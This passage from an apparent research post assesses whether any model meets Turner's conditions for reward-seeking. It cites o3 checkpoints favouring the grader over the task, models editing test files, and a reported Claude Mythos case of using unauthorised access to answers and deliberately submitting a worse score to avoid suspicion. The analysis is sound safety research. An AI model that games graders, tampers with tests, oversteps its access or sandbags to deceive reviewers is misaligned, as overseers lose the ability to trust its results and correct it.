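Changing a network's activations can make it worse at everything, so the result is convincing only to the extent that similar changes in unrelated directions do less damage. A model can also use a representation of the grader without having approval as a goal. If its goal is to write a working program, it may still need information about what format the tests accept, and removing that information would also lower its reward. The contrastive experiments address this problem better, because they make the grader's wishes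 conflict with someone else's.

### Has any model met Turner's conditions?

Turner's forecast would be wrong only if standard training led a model to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, and the model tried to influence the reward signal itself.

**Choosing reward over the task.** The style experiments don't test whether a model will choose reward over the task, since a program with loops works as well as one with comprehensions. The 87% figure from the promise experiment doesn't test it either, because a model that believes the grader rewards finishing can get the reward by completing the task. The reverse condition comes closer to a test. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it avoided breaking its promise 91% of the time, although this normally meant leaving the task unfinished. But a model that valued honesty for its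 own sake would do the same. The high rate of promise-breaking under the other belief suggests that this model didn't value honesty very much, but one or two dilemmas about honesty aren't a diverse set of tasks. The o3 checkpoint that returned an even number when asked for an odd one also chose the grader over the task, but that was a single selected transcript.

**Standard training.** The o3 checkpoints arguably meet this condition. They came from a real capabilities run. Højmark and colleagues added documents that described what graders reward, but the documents contained no instruction to pursue it and no example of an AI that did. Redwood's cheating models are less natural because Redwood trained them as examples of reward hacking.

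The o3 experiments don't show the model trying to influence its reward signal. The model supplied what it thought the grader wanted, and the experiments didn't measure any attempt to change the grader. Redwood's models did edit test files, which is reward tampering if the tests count as part of the mechanism that computes the reward, but Redwood's training had directly rewarded that behaviour. In a check after the belief finetuning, the Kimi K2.5 version edited the test file in 13% of attempts and the gpt-oss-120b version in 2%.

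Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes what looks like an attempt to deceive whoever reviewed the model's score, and Turner's third condition allows for deception. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But this is one incident, and the model gave up some of its score to avoid detection, so it doesn't show a reliable preference for reward over the task.

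None of these results meets all three conditions, so Turner's forecast still stands. However, the forecast doesn't cover models that pursue the grader's approval without tampering, and the contrastive method is meant to test for those. Its results suggest that the late o3 checkpoint often chose actions because of what it believed the grader would reward, at least on some coding tasks and in two situations where honesty had a downside.
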